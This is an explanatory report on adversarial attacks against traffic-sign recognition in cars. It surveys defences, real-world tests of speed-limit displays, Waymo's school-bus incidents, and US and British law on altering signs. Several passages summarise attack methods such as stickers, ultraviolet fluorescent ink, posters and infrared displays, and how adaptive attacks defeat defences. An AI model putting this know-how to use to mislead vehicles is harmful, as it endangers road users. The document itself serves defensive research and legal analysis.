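Many published defences have failed this kind of test. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a long cycle of such failures. Seven of nine defences at one 2018 conference relied on making the gradient hard to compute, which hinders the attacker's search but doesn't make the model harder to fool. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen more in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), even though the designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. No single attack method worked on all thirteen, so passing one standard test isn't enough to trust a defence.

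Zheng and colleagues compared eleven defences for detectors, using pictures of pedestrians instead of signs. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there. Attacks designed without taking the defences into account reduced the score to an average of 30.7 on undefended detectors. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 76.5, and PAD, which removes patches with the help of a large image-segmentation model, raised it to 76.1.

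When the attackers took the defences into account, they easily bypassed one called SAC, while PAD resisted them well. Zheng and colleagues think this is because PAD's complicated model makes the gradient hard to use. That explanation is worrying, because hard-to-use gradients also made the 2018 defences seem more secure than they were. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels over 400 metres. In tests with printed patches, it tended to mistake people for patches.

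Defences for signs have done no better. Ma and colleagues tried several against their DiffSign posters and found that most reduced the attack only partly, even at high strength. NAPGuard, which searches for patches, barely affected the detection of ordinary signs but did the least against the posters, because they look natural. Another defence, ContraNet, caught only the posters without text.

Yuan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Fluorescent Veil*, used fluorescent ink that shows up only when the attacker shines ultraviolet light on the sign. They report a 96.7% success rate for the attack against five popular defences.

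### Training on altered signs

Adversarial training is the most widely used defence. Ordinary training lowers the model's loss on clean pictures, while adversarial training lowers it on the worst pictures an attacker could make from them. It looks for model weights that minimise this total:

average over the pictures x of the largest J(f(x + δ), correct label) that any allowed change δ can produce

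J is again the loss and f is the model. For each batch of pictures, the program first searches for a harmful δ, as an attacker would, then adjusts the weights so that the model still gives the right label. The result depends heavily on which changes to the pictures the engineers allow.

In the usual version of adversarial training, the perturbation δ may change every pixel by a small amount. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested models trained this way on 40 pictures of stop signs with simulated stickers. Under the stronger attacks, even the best model classified fewer than half of the pictures correctly. A sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount, and the training had not covered such changes.

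Wu and colleagues therefore trained a model on pictures altered with small rectangles instead. Their program slid a grey rectangle across each picture to find the most harmful position, then filled the rectangle with the most harmful pattern. The rectangle covered about 5% of the picture. The new model classified over 90% of the stickered stop signs correctly, although no training picture contained those stickers. However, accuracy on unaltered pictures of sixteen kinds of sign fell from 98.7% to about 95%.

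That 90% also depends on the attack. *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design* (Shua, David and Sharif, 2024) tested the same training on seven European signs. The attack used four small stickers, each in a harmful position, that together covered about 5% of the picture. Accuracy was 67.5% for one type of network and 45.3% for another. The signs and pictures differed from Wu's, so the extra stickers don't explain the whole drop. But when Shua and colleagues compared attacks on a single model, four stickers consistently did more damage than one rectangle.

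An engineer can limit the loss of clean accuracy by mixing ordinary pictures into the training data. *IPG* (2025) describes training on equal shares of clean and attacked pictures, which still left clean accuracy somewhat lower than before. More seriously, protection against one kind of change often doesn't extend to others. A model trained on signs altered with rectangles, for example, may still misread a sign in a triangular shadow.

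Both sticker studies added the stickers digitally. Wu and colleagues expect real stickers to do less damage, because they must still work after being printed and seen from different views. *REAP* (Hingun, 2023) tested patches on over 14,000 signs with realistic angles and lighting, and its results also suggested that patches may be less dangerous than researchers had believed. But success in simpler simulations did not predict success in the realistic ones, so the defence that does best in a simple digital test may not do best on a road.

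### Training with descriptions of signs

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) proposes a method called LAMDA (Language-Anchored Model for Direction Alignment) that needs no attacked pictures. A vision-language model first describes training pictures of each sign in a sentence, such as "Octagonal red sign; mandatory stop." Another program converts the descriptions and the signs' names separately into lists of numbers, which are similar for texts with similar meanings.

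The classifier then learns from three losses at once:

total = ordinary loss + λ × description loss + μ × name loss

The description loss is low when the classifier's internal representation of a picture, once converted into the same kind of list, is closest to the correct sign's description. The name loss makes the classifier's scores reflect how similar the names are, so a picture of a "50" sign should score higher for "80" than for "no entry". The weights λ and μ were both 1 in the main tests. After training, the engineers discard the texts and the conversion step, so the finished classifier runs as fast as an ordinary one.

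MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested defences on four network designs, or backbones, using German and US sign collections and attacks with shadows, patches of natural light and RP2 stickers. One defence, LAMDA, improved accuracy in all 24 combinations of backbone, collection and attack, while each of the nine others made at least one result worse. LAMDA's largest gain under shadow was 12.5 percentage points, from 61.4% to 73.9% on German signs. Under natural light it was 13.2 points, from 42.3% to 55.5% on US signs. The defended classifier still misread about a quarter of the signs in the first case and almost half in the second. Other gains were small, including one of only 1.0 point.

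Clean accuracy rose in seven of eight cases and fell by 0.23 points in the other. On clean German signs, all four backbones ended at 99.99% after starting anywhere from 96.0% to 99.5%. These results are surprisingly uniform, so an independent replication is desirable. A control experiment does support the basic idea. When the researchers replaced the descriptions and names with irrelevant content, accuracy under shadow was 6.4 points lower than with ordinary training.

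A physical test used a real "Speed Limit 35" sign with two printed bars stuck on it, covering about 19% of its surface, and photographed from four distances. Across the four backbones, ordinary training gave 6 correct answers out of 16 and LAMDA gave 12. The farthest photograph was taken from less than five metres away, which a car at 50 km/h covers in about a third of a second.

The comparison left out adversarial training, because MohajerAnsari and colleagues allowed only methods that train on clean pictures. They also designed the digital attacks on two other classifiers and did not adapt them to LAMDA. The digital results therefore show better resistance to transferred attacks, and an attacker with access to the defended model might do much better. The researchers leave that test to future work.

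### Guarantees against any patch of a given size

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can change the classifier's answer, even if the attack is new. *PatchCleanser* (2021) achieves this for any classifier by covering parts of the picture with black squares, called masks. The masks overlap so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever the attacker puts it.

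Suppose the classifier outputs "50" for a clean picture of a "50" sign whichever one or two masks the program applies. If an attacker then adds a patch, the picture with a mask covering the patch is identical to the clean picture with the same mask. The classifier therefore still outputs "50", and it continues to do so when the program adds any second mask.

Another mask may leave the patch visible, and the classifier may output "80". But one of the second masks covers the patch, and adding it changes the output back to "50". PatchCleanser tests every minority output with all the second masks. It accepts one that never changes, and otherwise keeps the majority output. Either way the result is "50", even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

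PatchCleanser's proof requires the classifier to recognise a sign with two pieces missing, which is difficult when the sign's whole meaning is in two digits. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 pictures of German signs, using 36 masks in all 666 combinations of one or two. With one ordinarily trained network, they certified none of the 651 speed limit pictures, because a central mask made 30, 50 and 80 look the same.

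They then trained the classifiers on pictures with pairs of masks in place, especially over the centre. The table shows the share of pictures that their best network, a ResNet-50, classified correctly.

| Training | Clean, no defence | Clean, with defence | Guaranteed | Patched, no defence | Patched, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| With masks | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

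The patches in the last two columns were aimed at the undefended model, so an attacker who knew about the defence might lower the 85.7%, but not below the guaranteed 60.0%. The defence made results under attack slightly worse with ordinary training but improved them with the new training. However, a car using both would misread about 6% of clean signs, compared with under 1% for the ordinary network alone, which is a serious drawback if altered signs are rare.

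The guarantee covers one square patch of up to 2.4% of the picture. On a sign 75 cm wide that fills the picture, this is a sticker about 12 cm across. The 2017 stop sign had several stickers, and a shadow can cover much more, so both fall outside the guarantee. The certificate also comes from a clean picture with a known label, which a car on the road doesn't have. *MRCert* (2026) addresses how to certify pictures that already contain a patch, but its tests use general photographs, not signs.

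Running a classifier up to 666 times per picture is slow, but some certified defences are faster. In *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021), Metzen and Yatsura of Bosch's AI research centre checked 10,000 small photographs in 43 seconds. They could guarantee correct classification under a patch attack for 60% of them, but the classifier got only 86% right without an attack.

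### Changing the signs

Road signs follow published standards, which an authority could in principle change to make the signs easier for software to tell apart. Shua and colleagues tested this idea on seven warning and prohibitory signs. For each sign, a program compared the existing symbol with five alternatives, such as different silhouettes of a bicycle, and kept the one that gave the best accuracy under attack. It then adjusted the symbol's colour in small steps while training the classifier. The outer shapes stayed the same because they carry meaning.

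With the redesigned signs, accuracy under the four-sticker attack rose from 67.5% to 83.9%, and accuracy without an attack rose from 95.8% to 97.1%. Most of the improvement came from the colours. In an online study, 108 people chose the meaning of each sign from a list after seeing a key. They got 94% right with standard signs and 93% with the redesigned ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Drivers get no key, and Shua and colleagues say designers still need to consider colour-blind people.

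Yang (2024), in *RED*, changes the signs more drastically, replacing the plain background with a grid of coloured squares. The classifier labels many small parts of the picture separately and takes a majority vote, so a sticker can change only some of the votes. On current US signs, the classifier was right 65% of the time when it used a fifth of the picture. With a three-by-three coloured grid, it was right 99% of the time, because nearly every part of the sign was enough to identify it.

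Yang printed eight such signs and took about 50 photographs of each in different places and weather. With patches covering 10% or 30% of the picture, the classifier's accuracy was between 93% and 99%. These tests measured how well the classifier recognised the signs, but a multicoloured stop sign might well confuse drivers, who have learned to look for red.

To adopt either scheme, road authorities would have to change national standards, and in many countries probably an international convention, then replace the signs on every road. During the changeover, cars would have to read both old and new signs, and the old ones would be as easy to attack as before. Shua and colleagues tested synthetic pictures of only seven signs, out of at least 43 in the German collection, and write that their method is not ready for use.

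### Checking the camera against a map

An article in the AI Incident Database about the 2017 stickers recommends combining the classifier with the GPS positions of known signs. This gives the car a second source of information that a sticker can't directly change, but the car still needs a rule for when the two disagree.

Suppose the map shows a limit of 50 and the camera reads 80. A car that always follows the map will miss temporary limits at roadworks. The recital to the European rules suggests following the camera, but a car that always does so has no protection against a misread number.

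In an invented example, cars pass 10,000 signs on roads mapped with a speed limit of 50. At 20 of the signs, the map is out of date and the limit is now 80, and the camera reads 19 of them correctly. At the other 9,980, the limit is still 50, but the camera misreads 10 as 80. The camera is therefore right in 19 of the 29 cases in which it reads 80, or about two-thirds.

A car that chose the likelier limit would therefore drive at 80. But driving at 50 where 80 is allowed mostly delays people, while a car doing 80 in a 50 zone has more than two and a half times the kinetic energy in a crash that it would have at 50. With these figures, 50 is the better choice if wrongly driving at 80 does at least 1.9 times as much harm as wrongly driving at 50. An altered sign strengthens the case for caution because every car that passes it may make the same mistake, even if the average error rate elsewhere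 is low.

Roadworks usually lower the limit, so they are a good explanation when the camera reads 50 and the map lists 80, but a poor one for the reverse. A car that used the lower of the two limits would slow down for roadworks and also ignore a "50" sign altered to read "80". It would sometimes drive too slowly, for example where the map still lists a temporary limit after the roadworks have ended.

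This rule does not prevent the opposite attack. A poster that the camera reads as 5 km/h could make a car crawl along a fast road, which is also dangerous. A car with a driver could show both limits and let the driver choose. If the limit drops implausibly far, an automated car could slow down gently and look for a second sign or roadworks. The map also has to be independent of the camera. If its maker collects speed limits from passing cars, the false limit could end up in the map.

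### Earlier frames and other sensors

A car can also require several detections of a sign before acting on it. If an approach has five independent segments and the car has a 10% chance of detecting a false sign in each, it stores that sign in memory on 41% of drives when one detection is enough, but on only 0.9% when it requires three.

But the stricter rule makes real signs easier to hide. An attack that hides a sign in half of the segments succeeds on 3.1% of drives under the looser rule and 50% under the stricter one. Waiting also doesn't help against a pattern that works in nearly every frame, such as the shadow on the "Speed Limit 25" sign.

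Other sensors can check only part of what the camera detects. LiDAR can't read the number on a sign, but it could presumably detect that a projected sign has no metal plate behind it. It would be less useful against a printed poster, which is a real flat object. A filter that blocks infrared light would stop the infrared attacks. Adding a second detector offers limited protection, since DiffSign posters fooled eight different detectors in most scenes.

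### What cars on sale use

Only two of these measures are documented in production cars: the map as a fallback, in Mazda's manual, and the memory that Wang and colleagues found. Neither source describes its measure as a defence against altered signs, and using a map when the camera has read no number is different from using it to check a number the camera has read.

The evidence for adversarial training, LAMDA, certified defences and redesigned signs comes from research models. BMW partly funded the work on LAMDA, but its cars may not use it. Manufacturers may train their models on altered signs without announcing it, and outsiders could find out how well that works only by testing the cars.

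## Records of misread signs on ordinary roads

Cars on sale often display the wrong speed limit even when no attacker is involved. In 2026 Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove three cars on many kinds of road and compared the limit each car displayed with the actual limit. The worst car displayed the right limit for 91.3% of the distance but at only 74.3% of the points where the limit changed, as Awan (2026) reports in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*. Auto Express, in *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, names the three cars and says that the testers drove a little over 4,500 miles.

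| Car | Right limit, share of distance | Right limit, share of changes |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

The display can also be wrong because the camera missed a sign or the map is out of date, so not all of these errors are misread signs. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, told Auto Express that the Tesla struggled with LED speed limit signs and in the countryside, where its map data was poorer. He also said that the Tesla was usually wrong by 10 mph, while the BMW, which had the fewest errors, was much further out when it made a mistake.

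All three cars displayed limits that are not legal in the UK, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Some may have come from real signs that did not apply to the road, such as a 5 mph sign in a private car park. The "100" could have come from a speed sticker on a foreign coach, the kind of error Nissan's manual warns about. Thatcham says such readings can cause harsh braking or acceleration if the car's cruise control follows them.

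Al-Ani recommends that cars filter out any speed limit that the country doesn't use. This would also be a simple defence against some attacks, because a British car would ignore a poster that its camera read as "5". It wouldn't help if the camera read an altered "30" sign as "60", since Britain uses both limits.

Three cars are a small sample, but Thatcham told Autocar that their systems represent 10% of those in new cars (*Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*). Thatcham also did not mark cars down for updating their displays up to two seconds late.

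### How both scores can be true

Suppose a car drives 20 miles and the speed limit changes four times, once at the start of each stretch in this table.

| Stretch | Length | Real limit | Displayed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 11 miles | 70 | 70 |
| Main road | 5 miles | 50 | 50 |
| Village | 1.8 miles | 30 | 50 |
| Country road | 2.2 miles | 60 | 60 |

The car misses the "30" sign at the village and keeps displaying 50. It is wrong for 1.8 of the 20 miles, so it scores 91% by distance. It is also wrong at one of the four speed-limit changes, so it scores 75% by "event", as Thatcham calls it. The MG's results were almost exactly the same.

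The distance score is higher only because the village is short. If the car had got the motorway wrong and the village right, it would still have scored 75% by event but 45% by distance.

Thatcham's figures suggest that the real errors were short as well. The MG was wrong at 25.7% of the speed-limit changes but over only 8.7% of the distance. If every error began at a change, the average error was about a third as long as the average stretch between changes. For the BMW, the fraction was about a sixth. Either the errors fell mostly on short stretches or the cars corrected themselves before the next change, for example when they passed a second sign with the same limit.

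An error over a short distance can still be dangerous. In the example, a driver who trusted the display would go through the village at 50 instead of 30, yet the error would barely affect the distance score.

### What the official tests count

The European approval test measures reliability on the road by distance. The regulation from the European Commission defines the score as

TP_D = (d_correct / d_total) × 100%

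where TP_D stands for "true positive distance", d_total is the distance that counts towards the test and d_correct is the part of it with the right limit. The car needs 90% overall and 80% on each type of road. The drive covers 400 km of public roads, or a little over 300 km if the score has settled by then. Urban roads, other non-motorway roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of the distance must be in the dark. The manufacturer, the testing body and the approval authority agree on the route beforehand.

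These thresholds leave room for many errors in towns. If a quarter of a 400 km route is urban, a car can display the wrong limit for 20 of those 100 km and still pass, provided it displays the right limit for just over 93% of the other 300 km.

The score also leaves out some of the hardest signs. A stretch of road counts only if the national default limit applies or a sign in good condition shows the limit. The regulation excludes signs that are badly damaged or partly covered by leaves, snow or dirt. Thatcham's 91.3% is therefore not an official approval score, though it is just above the threshold. In a recital, the Commission acknowledges that cars may encounter "missing, vandalised, manipulated or otherwise damaged signs", and gives this as a reason for keeping the driver responsible.

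A separate test checks individual signs. The testing body puts up at least three different speed limit signs where the car's map doesn't list them, so the car can't rely on old map data to pass. The car must display each limit correctly within two seconds of passing the sign. But the signs are clean, the car has a clear view of each for at least a second, and three signs are too few to reveal an error that occurs once in ten signs.

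Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, started using both measures in 2026. Until 2025, according to its *On-road driving* page, it checked speed assistance on a route of only 100 km. Autocar reported that, under that procedure, Euro NCAP had described the speed assistance in the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series as "adequate". The new drives cover at least 2,000 km in three to five countries. The test cars carry their own LiDAR, radar and cameras to establish the actual speed limits.

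Under Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), a change in either the real speed limit or the displayed one counts as an event. This stricter measure matters for false signs because it catches brief errors. If a car on a motorway displays "5" for 200 metres and then returns to the right limit, the error hardly affects the distance score, and a test that looked only at real changes of limit would miss it. Euro NCAP would record it as an event that the car got wrong.

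This second measure is especially necessary because at least 60% of the route in each country is on highways and only 5% to 10% is in towns. A car could display the wrong limit on every kilometre in town and still score 90% by distance.

A bad score has modest consequences. Accuracy is worth 4 of the 40 points for vehicle assistance, two for accuracy by distance and two for accuracy by events, and a car that loses them can still go on sale. A car needs more than 80% to earn the distance points. The protocol prints the threshold for events as "> 80 -10%", which may mean 70%. A car with the MG's 74.3% would earn the event points at a threshold of 70% but not at 80%.

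### A research car on a campus

Current research models also make errors on clean signs. The best model in the main comparison by Zhao, Qi and colleagues got 95.3% right on the test images in their collection TS-1M, so it mislabelled about one image in 21. They then tested models on collections of signs that they had left out of the training data, usually along with all other pictures from the same region. The same model averaged 93.5%, and ResNet-50, an older standard model, averaged 89.0%. A car that crosses a border may face a similar difficulty.

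In a field experiment published in March 2026, the researchers drove a test vehicle along 1.4 km of university roads. One model labelled each sign, and a second, text-generating model described the rule it imposed. The resulting map recorded the position, label and rule for each of 34 signs. The paper gives no accuracy figure for the drive, so it shows that the method works as a whole but not how often it makes mistakes.

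The first model labelled two signs "Emergency Station", but the second model generated a different rule for each. One rule was that vehicles must not obstruct access and should yield to people and vehicles nearby, and the other was that stopping or parking is restricted. A driver could comply with both, but they are different duties. Software can label a sign correctly and still get the law wrong, and neither Thatcham's test nor the European one would detect this, because the rule on a speed limit sign is a number.

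### Robotaxis and school buses

A driver can override a wrong speed limit shown on the dashboard, but a robotaxi has no driver to do so. The best-documented robotaxi failures involve the stop arm on American school buses, a small stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus while children get on or off.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating cases in Austin, Texas, in which Waymo robotaxis passed stopped school buses. The school district had counted about two dozen by January 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Waymo said that none involved a collision and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. People also make this mistake. Six vehicles passed the bus in the 12 January incident that the NTSB is examining, according to the trade publication School Bus Fleet.

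The school bus cases may have little to do with reading signs. Waymo told the authorities that a software fault could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). A car that stops has presumably detected something, so the error probably came later, when the software decided how long to wait. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. A bystander may not be able to tell whether a car missed a stop sign or detected it and then made the wrong decision.

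Waymo updated the software in November 2025 and the following month filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. The update does not seem to have ended the problem. In November 2026 the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes NHTSA's statement in its filing that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

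That majority is hard to interpret because the number of incidents depends on how many stopped buses the cars met before and after the update, and on how carefully people were looking for violations. For the same reasons, two dozen incidents in one city don't give a failure rate.

### Whether the records would reveal an attack

The reports on Thatcham's drives and the public accounts of the Waymo inquiries do not attribute any error to a sign altered to fool software. Researchers made the altered signs in the experiments on models and cars, so those experiments don't show how often real attacks happen either.

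This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because the road tests could easily miss one. A tester who compares the display with the real limit finds the error but not its cause. If an altered sign still looks normal to people, the tester will probably record the misreading as an ordinary mistake.

A sudden change at one sign would be better evidence. Suppose cars of one model have read a "50" sign correctly for months and then all start reading "80", while other models still read "50". That would suggest an alteration, or possibly a faulty software update if those cars were also making new mistakes elsewhere. Someone would then have to inspect the sign before anyone cleaned or replaced it. A manufacturer that collects readings from its cars could search for such changes, but an outside tester who passes each sign once could not.

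### Easier ways to cause a crash

Attacks with computer-designed patterns might also be rare because they are a bad way to do harm. Gilmer and colleagues argued that someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction can simply cover the stop sign or knock it over. Removing the sign from view affects cars regardless of their software, whereas a subtle pattern takes expertise to design and may not work on the cars that pass.

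The argument also applies when nobody attacks the car. Wind can blow down a stop sign, and some junctions lack one that they should have. Every detector will also miss some signs in plain view. Better recognition can reduce only these misses, so the rest of the system has to keep the car safe when no sign is detected, for instance by watching for crossing traffic. A car that can do this should also cope with a stop sign hidden by stickers.

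Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence is not obviously an improvement if it makes a classifier more resistant to tiny alterations but worse at reading ordinary signs. The certified defence for German signs has this problem.

Thatcham's results strengthen the argument. A car as accurate as the BMW would get about 97 of every thousand speed limit changes wrong without any tampering. If someone altered one speed limit sign in every thousand, and the alteration always worked, the car would make roughly one more error per thousand. An engineer with limited time would prevent far more errors by improving the map and the reading of LED signs than by guarding against altered signs.

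### What a subtle alteration adds

The argument is strongest for hidden stop signs. It is less convincing when the alteration makes a car read a different sign, because precautions for a missing sign don't protect against a false one. A car that finds no speed limit sign can use its map or slow down, but one that reads an altered sign as "80" has no such reason for caution, and the European preference for real signs over maps would lead it to accept the number.

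An attacker could put up an ordinary fake "80" sign without using machine learning. But it would mislead people too, and a local driver or road worker might well notice that the limit had changed. A subtle alteration may stay up longer, and Gilmer and colleagues accept that it may also be easier to deny.

How much the extra time matters depends on how many cars are vulnerable. Suppose 2,000 cars a day pass a junction, and the authorities replace a fallen stop sign after one day. The missing sign affects 2,000 cars. Stickers that fool 5% of cars affect only 100 a day, but they reach the same total after 20 days and 9,000 after 90. An attack that works on a small share of cars can therefore affect more cars in total than a crude one that affects every car, if it stays in place long enough. The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has measured how long such stickers would survive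 on a real sign.

Subtle attacks also let the attacker choose victims. A fallen sign endangers everyone at the junction, including people who drive themselves, whereas the infrared display described earlier can be switched on for a single vehicle, leaving the sign normal for the next one. That would matter to someone who wanted to harm a particular person or one company's robotaxis, although the display has been tested only on research models.

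Another reply is that a pattern which fools one car may fool every car with the same software. When a human driver overlooks a stop sign, the next driver will usually see it. But in the tests on production cars, the one vulnerable model missed the altered stop sign on all three drives past it, and other cars of that model would probably do the same.

Repeated errors should be taken seriously, but they can also happen without an attacker. If a BMW i5 misreads a badly placed sign, other i5s with the same software and map will probably misread it too. An attacker's advantage is being able to choose the sign, and so pick a junction or bend where misreading it is likely to cause a crash.

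Shared software also lets a manufacturer correct the error in every car at once. The manufacturer first has to learn of the problem, which may take a long time if the sign looks normal. The update then has to work, and NHTSA is now asking whether Waymo's school bus fix does, a year after the company installed it.

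## Whether altering a sign to fool a machine is a crime

Suppose someone puts a few stickers on a stop sign at a public junction. People still read "stop", but an automated car classifies the sign as a speed limit, drives through the junction and injures a cyclist. A prosecutor could treat the stickers as an attack on the car's computer or as a danger on the road. Road offences fit the facts much better, but a lot of the legal debate has been about hacking.

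### Stickers under the American hacking statute

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), Calo, Evtimov and colleagues asked whether the act covers altered signs. Some of these researchers had worked on the 2017 sticker experiment. In their example, an engineer at a driverless car company tells its founder how to alter a stop sign so that a car speeds up. The founder takes the company's own cars off the road and alters signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars then misses a stop sign and hits another vehicle, injuring someone.

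The prosecutor would first have to show that the car contains a "protected computer". This is easy, because the Act covers almost any computer that affects interstate commerce, and a court has applied the definition to a mobile phone.

Access is much harder to prove. Several offences in the Act require the defendant to access a computer without authorization, or to exceed the access they have. The founder never connects to the car, whose camera takes the picture. Calo and colleagues discuss *United States v. Kane*, in which a gambler found that pressing an electronic poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it declare him the winner. The court accepted that the machine was a protected computer but refused to apply the Act because the gambler had not circumvented any security, and the founder has not done so either.

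Another offence in the Act doesn't require access. It applies to anyone who knowingly causes the "transmission" of a program, information, code or command and so intentionally damages a protected computer without authorization. Stickers arguably transmit information from the sign to the car. In *United States v. Mitra*, a court applied the transmission requirement to radio signals that jammed a police and emergency dispatch system. Calo and colleagues find that courts tend to read the Act broadly when public safety is at stake, but they think it "feels like a stretch" to compare small visual changes to an attack that shuts down a server.

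The next element is damage, which the Act defines as an impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Courts have found damage where floods of emails or phone calls stopped a business from using its systems. A prosecutor could argue that a false "speed limit" label impairs the integrity of the car's information. The defence would reply that the software is intact and will read the next sign correctly. The victim's injuries are not damage to a computer, but they would meet a separate requirement of serious consequences, such as physical injury or a loss of at least $5,000.

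Finally, the damage must be "without authorization". The founder had no permission to mislead a competitor's cars. But the manufacturer intended the camera to read whatever signs are in view, including those put up by strangers, and the false information came in through that camera.

Calo and colleagues concluded that a court could decide either way, and this uncertainty worried them for three reasons. A broad reading could encourage prosecutors to overreach, because the same argument would cover makeup that fools facial recognition. It could also deter researchers from testing real systems. A narrow reading might lead companies to neglect such attacks if regulators also stopped treating them as a security problem.

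The Act also punishes attempts, which makes a broad reading harder to limit. Calo and colleagues ask whether someone who alters a stop sign is attempting to attack every car that passes, even those driven by people.

### What Van Buren changed

In 2021 the US Supreme Court narrowed the access offences in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police sergeant had used his valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Court held 6–3 that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as particular files or databases (SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*). The sergeant was allowed to use the database, so his improper purpose did not make him guilty.

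In ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work the Court cited, compared the test to a gate. A person breaks the law only by getting past a gate that is down. The Court left open whether the gate must be technical. An analysis in Lawfare cites a footnote suggesting that the test might depend on authentication, such as a password.

A car's camera has no such gate between it and a street sign, so after *Van Buren* a charge based on access would probably fail. But the transmission offence doesn't require access, so a prosecutor could still argue that the stickers sent the car false information and damaged its system.

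Kumar, Penney, Schneier and Albert had expected a narrow ruling. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), they argued that it would improve security in the long run, because companies that could no longer rely on broad terms of service to deter attackers would have more reason to build technical protections. Few ordinary users read such terms, and the terms are unlikely to deter a serious attacker.

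The four spoke at the Black Hat security conference two months after the decision. According to SC Media's *Hacking laws are a round hole for machine learning's square peg*, they compared several kinds of attack, including tape on a stop sign and "poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. They thought only poisoning would cause damage under the Act. Albert told SC Media that attacks on machine learning are "much more like playing Go Fish" than hacking, because they don't require access to any part of a computer.

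This reading is more convincing for a stickered sign, because a sticker changes only the image one camera captures, whereas poisoning changes the model itself. But *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) still describes the Act's application to adversarial attacks as a significant open question.

### American offences that need no computer

A prosecutor could avoid the problem by charging the person with altering the sign. California's Vehicle Code, for example, forbids anyone without lawful authority to deface an official traffic sign or attach any material to it. The offence is complete once the stickers are on the sign, even if nobody misreads it, and the penalty is higher if a wilful violation injures or kills someone.

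A separate section of the code bans unofficial signs in view of a highway if they resemble official ones or attempt to direct traffic. This section is useful when the attacker doesn't touch an official sign. A roadside board reading "TURN LEFT", like those in the CHAI experiments, fairly clearly attempts to direct traffic. A DiffSign poster is a harder case, because only about a fifth of the people surveyed saw a real stop sign in it. Infrared light is harder still, because people can't see it and nothing is attached to the sign.

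Endangerment is a more serious charge. The Model Penal Code, a template that many states have drawn on, makes it an offence to recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so the case depends heavily on what the defendant knew. A teenager who puts a band's sticker on a stop sign probably doesn't know that a car might misread it, but the founder in the hypothetical case does.

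Most of the designs that Wang and colleagues tested had no effect on most cars, so someone who copied a pattern from a research paper could argue that the risk wasn't substantial. That argument wouldn't help someone who had already tested the stickers on the same model of car and seen them work.

If someone dies, the charge may be manslaughter. In 1997 a Florida jury convicted three young adults of manslaughter after a truck killed three teenagers at a junction where the stop sign was down. Prosecutors said the defendants had removed the sign, and the judge sentenced each of them to fifteen years. An appeals court reversed the convictions in 2001 because of improper remarks in the prosecution's closing argument. It did not rule out manslaughter for removing a stop sign, so the case still gives prosecutors some support.

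Such a case would be harder to prove with stickers, because prosecutors would have to show that the stickers caused the car to misread the sign, and that would depend on what evidence survived. If the car had only driver assistance, the defence could also blame the driver, who could still read "stop". The defence could not make that argument about a driverless car, because nobody would have been there to correct the error.

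### Danger to road users in Britain

In England and Wales, section 22A of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* comes close to describing the sticker case. It applies to anyone who intentionally, and without lawful authority or reasonable cause, does one of three things:

- causes anything to be on or over a road;
- interferes with a motor vehicle, trailer or cycle;
- interferes, directly or indirectly, with traffic equipment, which includes traffic signs.

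The act must also be one that a reasonable person would find obviously dangerous. In deciding this, the court must take into account anything the accused is shown to have known. This rule helps the prosecution, because a passer-by who can still read the sign has no reason to think the alteration dangerous. If the accused knew that the stickers made automated cars read the sign as a speed limit, the court asks whether the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person with that knowledge.

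In *Director of Public Prosecutions v D* (2006), two youths placed a recycling centre's metal sign in the lane of a country road at around midnight, when the road was unlit. Two women died in a crash just beyond it. Their car had been travelling well above the speed limit, and other drivers had passed the sign without difficulty. The trial judge dismissed the case because a careful driver would not have been in danger. The High Court ruled that the correct test was whether a reasonable bystander would see an obvious danger, and that such a bystander knows many people drive badly. It sent the case back for a new trial.

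By analogy, a defendant who knows that some cars misread a stickered sign shouldn't be able to argue in defense that other cars read it correctly. The prosecution also doesn't have to prove that the interference caused a crash.

The same case shows a limit of the section. The recycling sign did not count as traffic equipment, so the prosecution had to rely on the fact that it was on the road. A misleading poster on a private wall is neither traffic equipment nor on the road, so a prosecutor would have to argue that it interferes with the vehicle. That argument is possible but untested.

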